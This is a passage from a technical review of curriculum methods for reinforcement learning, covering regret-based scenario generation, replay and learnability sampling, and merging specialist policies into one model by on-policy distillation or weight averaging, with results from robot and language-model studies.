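The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both policies fail there. If the policies get more reward for solving a maze quickly, the generator gets the most for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. For example, if the reward for reaching the goal in n steps is 1 − n/200 and the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.9 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 20 steps and 0.5 for one that takes it 100 steps. Training therefore tends to start with short mazes and move on to longer ones as the protagonist improves.

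PAIRED agents solved 40% of the trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Each maze had 50 trials, so the Maze result is only nine successes, but no other method succeeded there.

PAIRED's weak point is its antagonist. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a car-racing simulator, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. These tracks had high estimated regret but offered little practice in difficult driving.

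The method's guarantee comes from treating training as a game. The adversary assigns a probability to each scenario θ and wins whatever regret the policy π has there, and the policy loses the same amount. At equilibrium, the policy solves

min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

At equilibrium, the adversary chooses only the scenarios where the policy's regret is highest, so the policy's average regret in training equals its maximum regret in any scenario. Any other policy would have at least as much average regret on the same mix of scenarios, and its maximum regret can't be lower than its average. So no other policy has a lower maximum regret.

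Dennis and colleagues proved a theorem on success and failure. Under its conditions, the equilibrium policy solves every solvable scenario. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium, and the adversary has only an estimate of the regret.

### Replaying and editing scenarios

Training a generator is slow and unstable. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, avoided it by storing scenarios the policy had already met and returning to the most promising ones. After each visit, the program scores the scenario by the average size of the critic's prediction errors. It then replays scenario i with probability

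P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer sets. P_stale is proportional to the time since the last visit. In the simplest setting, P_score is proportional to 1 divided by the scenario's rank, so among 100 scenarios the one with the highest score gets 19% of the score-based visits and the one with the lowest gets 0.19%.

The staleness term is needed because an old score was computed with an older policy. It also protects against forgetting, since every stored scenario is eventually replayed. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes how, when the list of scenarios is finite, the program replays more often as the policy visits more of the list.

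With 200 training levels per game, this method performed better than uniform sampling on new levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. It does not need to control how the simulator builds a level, so it is easy to add to an existing training program.

The original version had no guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* gives one, which weakens as more of the training uses random scenarios. If a fraction q of training uses replayed scenarios with the highest regret and the rest uses random ones, the equilibrium policy's worst-case regret is within 2B(1 − q) of the lowest possible, where B is the range of possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 when q = 0.95, but it rises to 1 when q = 0.5, which tells us nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

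Jiang, Dennis and colleagues therefore used new random scenarios only for scoring and trained the policy only on replayed ones. This *robust* version generalised better than the original in mazes and car racing, although the policy learned from fewer rollouts.

ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random changes to stored high-regret scenarios and keeps the results whose regret is still high. MADRID searches for failures in much the same way. ACCEL can reach complicated scenarios that random generation would almost never produce. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues started one version from single-room worlds with one object and one-step instructions. Repeated edits alone produced training scenarios about as useful as those from a much more varied generator.

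ACCEL assumes that similar scenarios have similar regret. A locked door can break this assumption, because moving it by one square may block the only route to the goal and force the agent to find a key.

### When the highest regret cannot fall

An adversary with access to the exact regret could stop the policy from learning anything useful. Beukman and colleagues give the example of adding ordinary mazes to the two indistinguishable T-mazes. Even the best shared policy has a regret of 1 in the T-mazes, while regret in an ordinary maze can't exceed 0.9 because a perfect run earns at most 0.9. At equilibrium the adversary therefore chooses only T-mazes, and the policy keeps guessing at the junction and never trains on ordinary mazes.

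The minimax-regret guarantee still holds. The policy's worst-case regret is 1, the lowest possible, even if it fails every ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. They propose a stricter goal, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, which repeats the game on the scenarios that remain:

1. Find the equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur in the scenarios the adversary chose.
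3. Remove those scenarios and play the game again on the rest, changing the policy only for other histories.
4. Repeat until the adversary has chosen every scenario.

Freezing the behaviour preserves the original guarantee. Each new round can lower the worst-case regret among the remaining scenarios and never raises it. However, in a maze that begins exactly like a T-maze, the agent follows the frozen behaviour until its observations differ from those in the T-maze.

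Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure with a single network. It runs robust replay for a fixed number of steps, then opens a second store of scenarios and rejects any that the agent couldn't tell apart from earlier ones. It updates the policy only on the parts of a rollout that could not have occurred in the earlier scenarios. A few rounds, such as four, replace the full procedure.

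One test of ReMiDi used a game in which the agent has to choose the correct lever out of 64. The adversary could either hide the correct lever or show it and cut the reward at stake to a tenth. Robust replay trained almost entirely on hidden levers, so it never learned to use the information when the correct lever was shown. ReMiDi always chose the correct lever when it was shown.

Another test used four simulated robots. The adversary could choose either a walking task with disturbed movements or a guessing task with a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return over ten training runs when the robots walked without disturbances.

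| Robot | Robust replay | Worst-case adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to contain irreducible regret. In a milder test, where the adversary could blindfold the agent, robust replay trained the agent almost entirely on mazes with the blindfold on, and it still learned to solve many ordinary mazes. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories are possible in each scenario. A small simulator can provide this information, but for a robot or a language model it would have to be estimated.

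### What the usual regret estimates measure

Because the best possible return in a scenario is usually unknown, replay methods commonly use one of two substitutes for exact regret:

- **Positive value loss** averages the amounts by which results exceeded the critic's predictions, and counts disappointing results as zero.
- **Maximum Monte Carlo** takes the highest return the policy has ever earned in the scenario and subtracts the critic's predictions.

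Both regret estimates can miss the scenarios an engineer cares about most. If a scenario is solvable but the policy has never solved it, the policy's highest return there is 0, so the Monte Carlo estimate is also about 0, although the true regret is 1.

Rutherford and colleagues checked the estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation maps, spread evenly over success rates from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that mastered maps often scored as high as those solved half the time. The researchers suspect the critic can't predict returns well from the robot's limited view.

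They also measured what the methods had stored, averaged over training. Learnability can be at most 0.25.

| Maps | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Replay with maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| All randomly sampled maps | 69% | 0.01 |
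| Maps chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the maps that the regret-based methods stored were hardly more useful than random ones, and the policy had already mastered most of them. True failure rates on solvable maps gave strong results, which suggests that regret is a sound target but that these methods estimate it poorly.

### Learnability

Learnability, p(1 − p), is the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. It also appears in policy gradients. In the two-scenario bandit of Schaul and colleagues, it sets the length of each scenario's gradient. In a group-relative method, the average squared advantage in a group of G answers is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G if the advantages are not rescaled.

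There is no worst-case guarantee. Rutherford and colleagues cite a proof that, in two simple settings, choosing the most learnable scenario gives the largest expected improvement from the next step. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, works as follows in the robot-navigation task:

1. Generate 5,000 random maps and run the current policy on each for 2,000 steps.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each map and keep the 100 with the highest values.
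3. Train on these maps for 50 updates, then start again.

In a test of robustness, each policy ran on 10,000 new solvable maps, then again on the maps where it had done worst. Policies trained by learnability did better on their worst maps than policies trained by replay, ACCEL or domain randomisation, although all the methods performed about equally well on average over the full set. Training by learnability therefore helped with rare failures, which are what an engineer with a list of failures needs to fix.

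Each round uses 10 million simulator steps to score and choose maps, and about 6.6 million to train on them. The scoring adds little time on fast simulators that run thousands of copies in parallel, but it would be impractical with a physical robot. For language models, the groups of answers used in training already provide a noisy estimate of the success rate for each prompt, so a problem that the model rarely solves will often get a weight of zero.

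Learnability sampling could also make interference worse. In the two-scenario bandit with success rates of 50% and 5%, the lower success rate falls at a rate of 0.0074 under uniform sampling. Sampling by learnability gives the stronger scenario 84% of training and speeds the fall to 0.0185, while sampling by failure rate slows it to 0.0023. The effect may be small where gradients conflict less, but it is a reason to watch scenarios with low success rates.

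Learnability can also be high for scenarios that a policy solves by chance. A policy that guesses at the junction of a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability even though the policy has nothing left to learn from it. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, warn that such scenarios can stay in training indefinitely. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes, which would be zero for a policy that only guesses.

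### Better estimates and new scenarios

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best rule depends on what makes a scenario hard. In the mazes it studies, a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. Few random mazes require the key, but those that do require a skill the others don't teach. Learnability sampling did poorly on these mazes. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because it uses only the outcome of each attempt. It also excludes mazes the agent has never solved, and a maze can have a 50% success rate without requiring the key.

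Their alternative estimate, *maximised negative advantage*, measures how far the agent's expected return drops after it has been doing well. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.5 at the start, 0.9 once the agent is holding the key and 0.2 after it has wandered into a dead end. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret over this stretch is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The full method averages such differences over many stretches. An overoptimistic critic could give an impossible maze a high score, so the method sets the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved.

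Replay with this estimate did much better on the key mazes than replay with either older estimate. The best results came from combining the estimate with DEGen, a generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. This lets the generator receive rewards during the rollout instead of only at the end, which makes learning easier. DEGen's lead grew when the training mazes were enlarged from 13 × 13 squares to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21. These comparisons used equal numbers of policy updates, but DEGen took about four times as long to train. On ordinary small mazes, DEGen did no better than replay with the new estimate.

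Mitsides and colleagues used a language model to write scenarios as code. Their method, DiCode, trains an agent for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight through dungeons. The language model, Qwen3-235B, receives a description of an existing scenario and the agent's success rates. It writes a Python program that sets the starting equipment, surroundings, rules and goal. DiCode builds on an existing scenario only if the agent solves it at least half the time and still solves any earlier variants of it less than a quarter of the time. In every update, 20% of the simulation also runs the original game, so that the agent doesn't drift away from it.

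After two billion steps, DiCode agents averaged a return of 48.55 in new worlds, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative, ordinary training on the unmodified game. Prioritised replay and learnability sampling did no better than ordinary training, probably because they could choose only among random terrains, and the terrain doesn't change which skills the game requires.

Some of the gains were in tasks that the other agents always failed. DiCode agents defeated one late-game enemy in 15% of episodes and another in 11%, while all the others stayed at 0%. Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement came from:

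| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Random choice of the scenario to modify | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent | 41.12 |

Scenarios generated without information about the agent were no more useful than the original game. Setting goals without changing the starting equipment or the rules helped little, which fits the earlier evidence that a policy needs an easier variant or a better starting point when it always fails. Choosing at random lowered the average by only two points, but success against the two late-game enemies fell to 0.6% and 0.1%.

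Another approach is to give the program that picks scenarios, the *teacher*, a fuller description of the policy. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, describe the policy by its scores in 10 to 15 fixed test environments. The teacher reads these scores and sets the parameters of the next training environment. Its reward is

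(sum of the changes in score) − η · (standard deviation of the changes / their mean)

where η sets the importance of even progress. If one update raises two scores by 10 points each and another raises one by 30 and lowers the other by 10, the sum is 20 in both cases. The penalty is zero for the even update and 2.8η for the uneven one. This is one of the few rules that directly discourages gains in one scenario at the expense of another.

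The SHED method did better than PAIRED, ACCEL and domain randomisation in a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and mazes, over five runs each, when each policy was limited to 50 training environments. But its teacher first had to train 50 other policies, using about 2,500 environments, so the method is worthwhile only for someone who will train many policies on similar tasks.

Li and colleagues also found that ACCEL did worse when they emptied its store of old scenarios before training each new policy. This is evidence that good training scenarios are worth keeping for the next policy, but it doesn't measure forgetting, because every policy started from scratch.

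### Which rule to use

For a fixed list, a mixture of uniform and learnability sampling is a sensible starting point. With 30% uniform sampling, the three groups in the example receive 59%, 39% and 1.5% of training. Uniform sampling keeps testing mastered scenarios and gives each of the five unsolved ones about 30 attempts in every 10,000 rollouts. If the policy begins to solve one of these 10% of the time, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the chance is only about a quarter. The right proportion of uniform sampling probably varies by task. Rutherford and colleagues drew half of the scenarios at random in one maze benchmark and none in robot navigation.

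Sampling scenarios by failure rate is a good alternative if every scenario on the list is solvable and the policy already succeeds occasionally in each. It gives more weight to the scenarios where the policy fails most often, which matters if success rates in those scenarios fall while others rise. Scenarios where the policy always fails need hints, resets or easier variants before extra sampling can help.

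When a simulator can generate scenarios, the engineer should first score a few thousand random ones. If enough of them have intermediate success rates, choosing scenarios by learnability is simple and effective. If almost none do, editing useful scenarios or having a language model write variants is more promising. When a rare feature such as a locked door makes scenarios difficult, there is better evidence for the newer regret estimate than for learnability. The original failures should always stay in the mixture, because generated scenarios can drift towards problems that nobody needs the policy to solve.

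If some scenarios may be impossible, it is best to test for that directly. In a maze, a standard path search can check whether a route exists, and sampling by failure rate is safe once the impossible mazes are removed. Without such a test, failure replay and worst-case adversaries are poor choices. Learnability and the newer regret estimate avoid impossible scenarios because they give no weight to anything the policy has never solved. This also excludes hard but solvable scenarios that it has not solved yet, so those need a small share of training set aside for them. The program should also reduce the share of any scenario whose success rate stays near 50% for a long time, since success there may depend on a guess.

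## Training specialists and merging them into one policy

If performance on a scenario stalls in joint training but improves once the policy trains on that scenario alone, engineers can first train a specialist for each group of related scenarios, so that the groups don't interfere with one another. They then train a single policy to match all the specialists.

Training one policy to match the specialists is easier than ordinary joint training because the specialists can already handle their scenarios. A policy that learns from a specialist's action probabilities gets a training signal even when all its own rollouts fail.

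### From policy distillation to generalist-specialist learning

In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised *knowledge distillation*, in which a small network, the *student*, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger *teacher*. These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's top choice. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 50% and 49%, the student learns that both are good, while a recording of the teacher's action would show only one of them.

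Rusu and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in the same year, in *Policy Distillation*. They trained separate agents on Atari video games, then trained one network to match them all. The merged network did better than a network trained jointly on the same games.

Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, used specialists only once joint training had stopped working:

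1. Train a generalist on all the scenarios until its performance levels off.
2. Make copies of it, and train each copy on a small group of scenarios.
3. Record the specialists' successes and resume training the generalist, with an extra reward for behaving as the recordings do.

Specialists trained after joint training plateaus start with the skills that many scenarios share, so they don't each have to learn them again.

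### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

In 2026, language-model developers often merge specialists by *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The student usually starts from the same model as the specialists, whose weights stay fixed. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and look up which specialist covers its subject.
2. Let the student write an answer.
3. Have the specialist read that answer and compute, at every position, how probable it considers each possible next token.
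4. Change the student's weights so that its own probabilities move closer to the specialist's at those positions.

The student minimises

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | hₜ) ‖ π_k(· | hₜ) ) ]

where E is the average over prompts and over answers that the student writes, π_θ is the student, π_k is the specialist for the prompt, and hₜ is the prompt together with the tokens before position t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

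KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero only when p and q are identical. Researchers call this version the *reverse* KL because the student's probabilities come first. It mainly penalises the student for choosing tokens to which the specialist gives low probability. If the student gives a token 10% and the specialist gives it 0.1%, that token alone adds 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46. The reverse KL penalises the student less for leaving out a good option. If the specialist uses two methods equally often and the student always uses one of them, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. It would be infinite if the two sets of probabilities were swapped.

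An answer of 1,000 tokens gives the student 1,000 comparisons with the specialist, whereas a success-or-failure reward gives it one number. But the student still learns slowly if it assigns almost no probability to the specialist's choices. The table shows the size of this effect in the two-scenario bandit of Schaul and colleagues. It gives the time a scenario takes to reach a 50% success rate when the policy trains on it alone, with a specialist that succeeds 99% of the time.

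| Starting success rate | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 54 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 49 | 4.0 |

The reverse KL gradient and the reinforcement-learning gradient both contain the factor J(1 − J), where J is the student's success rate. Distillation multiplies this factor by the difference between the specialist's and the student's log-odds of success, which grows as the student falls further behind. At a success rate of 0.1%, distillation is therefore about ten times faster than reinforcement learning, but about twelve times slower than supervised learning.

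For the same reason, distillation reduces interference but doesn't remove it. If the bandit policy starts with success rates of 50% and 5% on two scenarios and trains on both together, the 5% rate falls to about 2% under reinforcement learning before it recovers. It falls only to about 4% under on-policy distillation, and recovers much sooner.

### Why copying recorded successes is weaker

A simpler way to merge specialists is to record their successful rollouts and train the student to imitate them. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no new rollouts from the student. But the student eventually makes a mistake and reaches a state that the recordings don't contain. If it has a 1% chance of departing from the recorded behaviour at each step, about 63% of its 100-step rollouts will include at least one departure. Successful recordings rarely show how to recover, so one mistake tends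 to lead to others.

On-policy distillation avoids this because the specialist supervises the student in the states the student actually reaches. The idea goes back to DAgger, a 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in which an expert labels the states the learner visits. ASTEROID, which teaches a student to search behind doors, also queries an expert about the student's own history.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, measured how much the success rate on real robots falls when one policy imitates specialists instead of handing control to them. They started from a large pre-trained robot policy that could handle most of a long task but failed in short phases that required precision, such as inserting a peg. For each of these phases, they trained a small specialist by reinforcement learning. When the specialist took over for the precise phase of a two-armed peg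 insertion, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. After the large policy was trained to imitate ten recordings of the two policies working together, it succeeded in 18 of 30.

Besides the drift, the specialist's jerky movement was a problem, because the student copied it along with the useful corrections. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran the specialist again on the recorded states and used its new actions, instead of the recorded ones, as targets.

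| What the student imitates in the recorded states | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The recorded action | 60.0% |
| One new action from the specialist | 66.7% |
| Eight new actions, weighted equally | 76.7% |
| Eight new actions, weighted by the specialist's critic | 90.0% |

The critic predicts the return of each action, so the student learns most from the actions with the highest predicted returns. Better targets alone closed 30 points of the 40-point gap between copying and having the specialist take over, before the student had trained on any of its own states.

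The next experiment kept these targets but changed the states the student trained on. With 20 specialist rollouts, the student succeeded in 90% of trials at peg insertion and 80% at clearing a table. With ten specialist rollouts and ten of its own, it succeeded in every trial of both tasks. The improvement at peg insertion was only three trials out of 30, which could easily be chance, but the improvement at clearing the table was six, which is more convincing. Even with 50 specialist rollouts, the student cleared the table in only 90% of trials.

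The critic also had to keep learning in this second stage. The student's performance gradually declined with a frozen critic or equal weights for the eight actions, probably because the critic had not learned to judge the states the student now reached.

Copying recorded successes can still be the practical way to merge specialists. In *AdaDexTrack*, Adalibieke, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a very large set of specialists, each of which made a robot hand follow one kind of motion. They merged the specialists by imitating their recorded successes, because several rounds of querying them at every visited state would have taken too much time and computation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, corrected the merged policy's remaining errors while it ran.

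### Comparisons with joint training on reasoning tasks

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, compared merging specialists with joint training on four kinds of puzzle. They trained a four-billion-parameter specialist on each kind and merged the four into an eight-billion-parameter student. The table gives success rates in per cent. For the trained students, each figure is an average over five checkpoints spread through training, so it reflects both how fast the method learned and its final performance.

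| Training | Liars and truth-tellers | Quantum lock | String manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 57.5 | 46.6 | 32.0 | 42.5 | 44.65 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 47.68 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 57.1 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 43.10 |
| Distillation plus reward | 65.9 | 44.1 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 47.47 |
| On-policy reverse distillation | 80.7 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 55.0 | 58.77 |

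Plain distillation improved quickly, then levelled off close to the specialists' average. This is expected, because its training objective minimizes divergence from the teachers, which is lowest when the student behaves exactly like them, even if it could do better. Joint reinforcement learning improved more slowly but overtook the specialists on average and beat plain distillation by 4.6 points.

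The best method, on-policy reverse distillation, is a mixture of the two. It scored 11.09 points more than joint training and 14.12 more than the specialists' average. The student trains on rewards for its own answers, and the specialists only change how strongly some parts of each update count. At each token, the method works as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient that the reward produces on the student's token scores.
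2. Compare the specialist's token probabilities before and after its own reinforcement learning. Scale the difference in log-probabilities to length 1 and call it d.
3. Update the student with g′ = g + λ(g·d)d, where λ is 0.5.

This multiplies the part of the gradient along d by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. If g = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the result is (4.5, 4). If g = (−3, 4), the result is (−4.5, 4), so the method also strengthens steps away from the specialist when the reward supports them. It amplifies these opposing steps gradually more over training, because rewards for the policy's early answers are a less reliable reason to depart from the specialist.

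The specialists don't have to be very good. In a test on one type of puzzle, about liars and truth-tellers, a specialist that solved 29% of the problems helped a larger student reach about 88%. But the method only works if the student sometimes earns a reward. When Park and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter student whose answers were mostly invalid, most groups of answers earned identical rewards and gave no gradient. Reverse distillation, reinforcement learning and distillation combined with reward all stayed below 20%, while plain distillation from the same specialist reached 40.5%. Plain distillation can therefore help a student get its first successes, after which training with a reward can take it beyond its teacher.

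The specialist's change in behaviour can also include habits unrelated to solving the task. On a puzzle about a coloured cube, the specialist had learned to write much shorter answers, and the student copied this too strongly and stalled at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues measured the specialist's change from a later checkpoint, after its answers had already become short, the student reached 89.5%.

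All the students had the same number of rollouts and updates, but these counts exclude the training of the four specialists. Reverse distillation reached the specialists' level with 55% fewer updates than joint training, which is at most 165 fewer in a run of 300. If each specialist took 100 updates, and each of those used half the compute of a student update, training all four would take as much compute as 200 student updates, more than reverse distillation saves. Unless the specialists already exist, the method's higher success rate is a better reason to use it than the reduction in student updates.

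### Comparisons on robots

The ten-object grasping experiment by Lee and colleagues was more favourable to merging. Their ten specialists averaged 94.3%, and the jointly trained policy averaged 56.0%. A policy trained on 1,000 recordings of the specialists' successes for each object reached 68.3%.

The merged policy also had less information. The specialists and the jointly trained policy had the simulator's exact data on the object and a recorded human motion to follow, while the merged policy had only its depth camera, joint positions and one touch signal per fingertip.

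But the choice of inputs and network design explains much of the 12-point lead over joint training. Without touch input, the merged policy reached 55.5%, almost the same as joint training. A version that received the object's identity and exact position instead of the camera image reached 53.4% without touch and 58.4% with it. Two other network designs, trained on the same recordings with exact positions, reached only 45.2% and 20.2%. These results are good evidence that merging can match joint training with less information, but weaker evidence that merging itself is better.

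The merged policy also performed much worse than the specialists, though the gap varied widely between objects. It was 3.6 points for a bottle of bleach and 46.8 points for a mug. The missing information may explain some of this. Another possible cause is the filter on the recordings, which kept a rollout only if the specialist then succeeded in five further attempts with varied starting positions. A specialist that succeeds 76% of the time, like the one for the pudding box, would pass this test only about a quarter of the time, so the recordings probably contained fewer difficult situations.

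The comparison is fairly even in the amount of training, because the specialists together used as many updates as the joint policy. The merged policy needed extra training on the recordings, but no further reinforcement learning.

Jiang and colleagues limited each method to 50 robot rollouts per task. Their own method used 30 to train the specialists, ten for recordings and ten for the student's own attempts. It succeeded in all 30 trials on each of six tasks. Two methods that applied reinforcement learning to the whole policy did well on the two short tasks. On the four long tasks, their success rates were 33% and 20% at peg insertion, and neither ever succeeded at bagging groceries, clearing the table or putting toys in a drawer.

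This is the strongest evidence here for training specialists when rollouts are scarce. However, the specialists covered phases of one task rather than separate tasks, and a person had to mark where each critical phase began. Much of the benefit probably came from giving a reward at the end of each phase instead of only at the end of the task.

### What a good merge requires

Plain on-policy distillation can fail badly when the specialists have moved far from their common starting point. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists in areas such as instruction following, image perception and business tasks. Large amounts of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning had changed these specialists more than reinforcement learning alone usually does. The researchers measured the share of the specialists' gain that each merged model recovered:

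recovery = (merged model − starting model) / (specialists − starting model)

Each term is an average score over the six areas, with each specialist counted only in its own area.

| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Imitating the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| Distilling on the specialists' answers | 24.2% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best other way of combining the weights | 42.3% |
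| Strongest earlier variant of on-policy distillation | 79.8% |
| Full method | 97.0% |

Training on the student's own answers instead of the specialists' raised recovery only from 24.2% to 30.0%, so on-policy training alone was not enough. Plain distillation lowered the score on multi-step business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3. The recovery percentages make small differences look large, because the specialists improved on the starting model by only 3.6 points on average. The full method beat the strongest earlier variant by 0.6 points.

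Liang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see what mattered. Four parts had large effects:

- **Equal weight for each specialist.** If the loss averages over all tokens, subjects with long answers dominate. General reasoning answers averaged 5,500 tokens and perception answers 1,100, so with equal numbers of prompts, reasoning would count five times as much. Averaging this way lowered recovery by 30.6 points.
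- **A frozen copy of the starting student.** This copy acts as one more teacher, on prompts the original model could already answer, and stops the student from drifting too far. Leaving it out cost 30.5 points.
- **A start halfway to the specialists.** The student began as the average of the original model's weights and all the specialists' weights. Beginning from the original model cost 19.9 points.
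- **Prompts where the specialist has something to teach.** The training used problems that the specialist solved and the original model did not. Random prompts cost 13.9 points, even though they made the student's probabilities more similar to the specialists'.

Starting from the averaged model helps because distillation works better once the student gives some probability to what the specialist would do, as the bandit example illustrates. The student and the specialists initially differed in which next tokens were plausible. The original model shared 69% of the general-reasoning specialist's 32 most likely tokens, and the averaged model shared 75%.

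General reasoning still lagged after this training, so Liang and colleagues averaged the general-reasoning specialist into the student again and trained for ten more updates. This brought general reasoning to 99.6% of the specialist's score but made the student less similar to the domain-reasoning specialist, so they had to use that specialist as a teacher again too. When they didn't, domain reasoning dropped to 96.6% of its specialist's score. Repairing one skill late in training can thus damage another, as in joint training.

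### Use in 2026 language models

Several developers have adopted this scheme for their released models. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters that learned from twelve specialists. Three covered reasoning in mathematics, science and code, five covered work with tools, such as programming and web search, and four covered behaviour towards users, including safety and declining to answer when appropriate. Upstage first trained the shared model with reinforcement learning on many subjects together and then trained the specialists, a sequence similar to generalist-specialist learning.

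The merge used no reward for correct answers. Distillation needs only one answer per prompt, whereas a group-relative method needs several, so 256 rollouts can cover 256 prompts instead of the 32 they would cover with eight answers each. Without a reward, the student also can't exploit a faulty grader during the merge. Upstage accepted that the student would have little room to surpass its teachers, because the aim was to match twelve models that were already strong. This doesn't contradict the results of Park and colleagues, whose student was twice as large as its teachers and had more to gain from a reward.

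Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) merged seven specialists into a 314-billion-parameter model. Six learned by reinforcement learning, on tool use, professional work, long documents, mathematics, code and science, and chat. The seventh, for software engineering, learned only by supervised training, so the merge does not depend on how a specialist acquired its skill. The method also works for very small models. Alibaba's *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 300-million-parameter model for phones that learned from four specialists in knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code.

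Specialists are popular partly because different teams can work on different skills at the same time, each with its own data and reward, and a failed experiment on one skill does not spoil the others. Their wide use shows that training specialists and merging them is practical for large models, but it does not show that the merged model is better than one trained jointly with the same effort.

### Merging the weights directly

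If the specialists started from the same model, it is possible to combine their weights without training a student. The usual formula adds a fraction of each specialist's change to the original weights:

θ_merged = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + α_K(θ_K − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original model, θ₁ to θ_K are the specialists, and the numbers α set how much of each specialist's change from θ₀ to keep. If every α is 1/K, the result is the average of the specialists. If every α is 1, the result is the original model plus the sum of the changes, as Zhu and colleagues used in Parallel-RL.

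Chang, Wu and colleagues (*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, 2026) had much more success with averaging than Liang and colleagues. Their five specialists covered subjects such as reading documents, operating computer interfaces and understanding physical scenes. The original model averaged 58.1 across the subjects, and using the best specialist for each subject raised the average to 70.9. To merge the specialists, they randomly dropped some of the changes training had made to each one, enlarged the rest to compensate, and averaged them. The merged model scored 67.6 without further training. On-policy distillation starting from the original model took 200 updates to reach the same level.

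Weight merging and distillation also worked well together. After 50 updates of distillation, the averaged model reached 69.8 and had improved in every subject. When distillation started from the averaged model, sampling all subjects equally worked as well as or better than the more elaborate schedules the researchers tried.

Part of the averaged model's strength may come from the document and interface specialists, which, unlike the others, had already trained on all five subjects before they specialised. The document specialist alone had a mean score of 68.4, slightly higher than the averaged model's, and reached 69.7 after the same distillation. Averaging five narrow specialists might therefore work less well.

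How far the specialists are from their starting model probably matters too. Liang and colleagues point out that most earlier studies used specialists trained only by reinforcement learning, which changes a model relatively little. Averaging the weights of such specialists or imitating their recorded answers recovers most of the gain. In their own experiment, averaging recovered 74% of the gain in business understanding but left general reasoning worse than in the original model. They also mixed the original model with one specialist at a time in different proportions. Business understanding improved after a small step towards its specialist, while reasoning hardly improved until the mixture was almost entirely its specialist, and an average of seven models can't be that close to all of them.

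A more careful method takes account of the inputs that each part of a network receives. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, treat each layer of the network as a separate problem. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, and the merged layer should give nearly the same output as each specialist's layer on the inputs that specialist typically receives:

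W_merged = the W that minimises Σ_k E_k[ |Wx − W_k x|² ]

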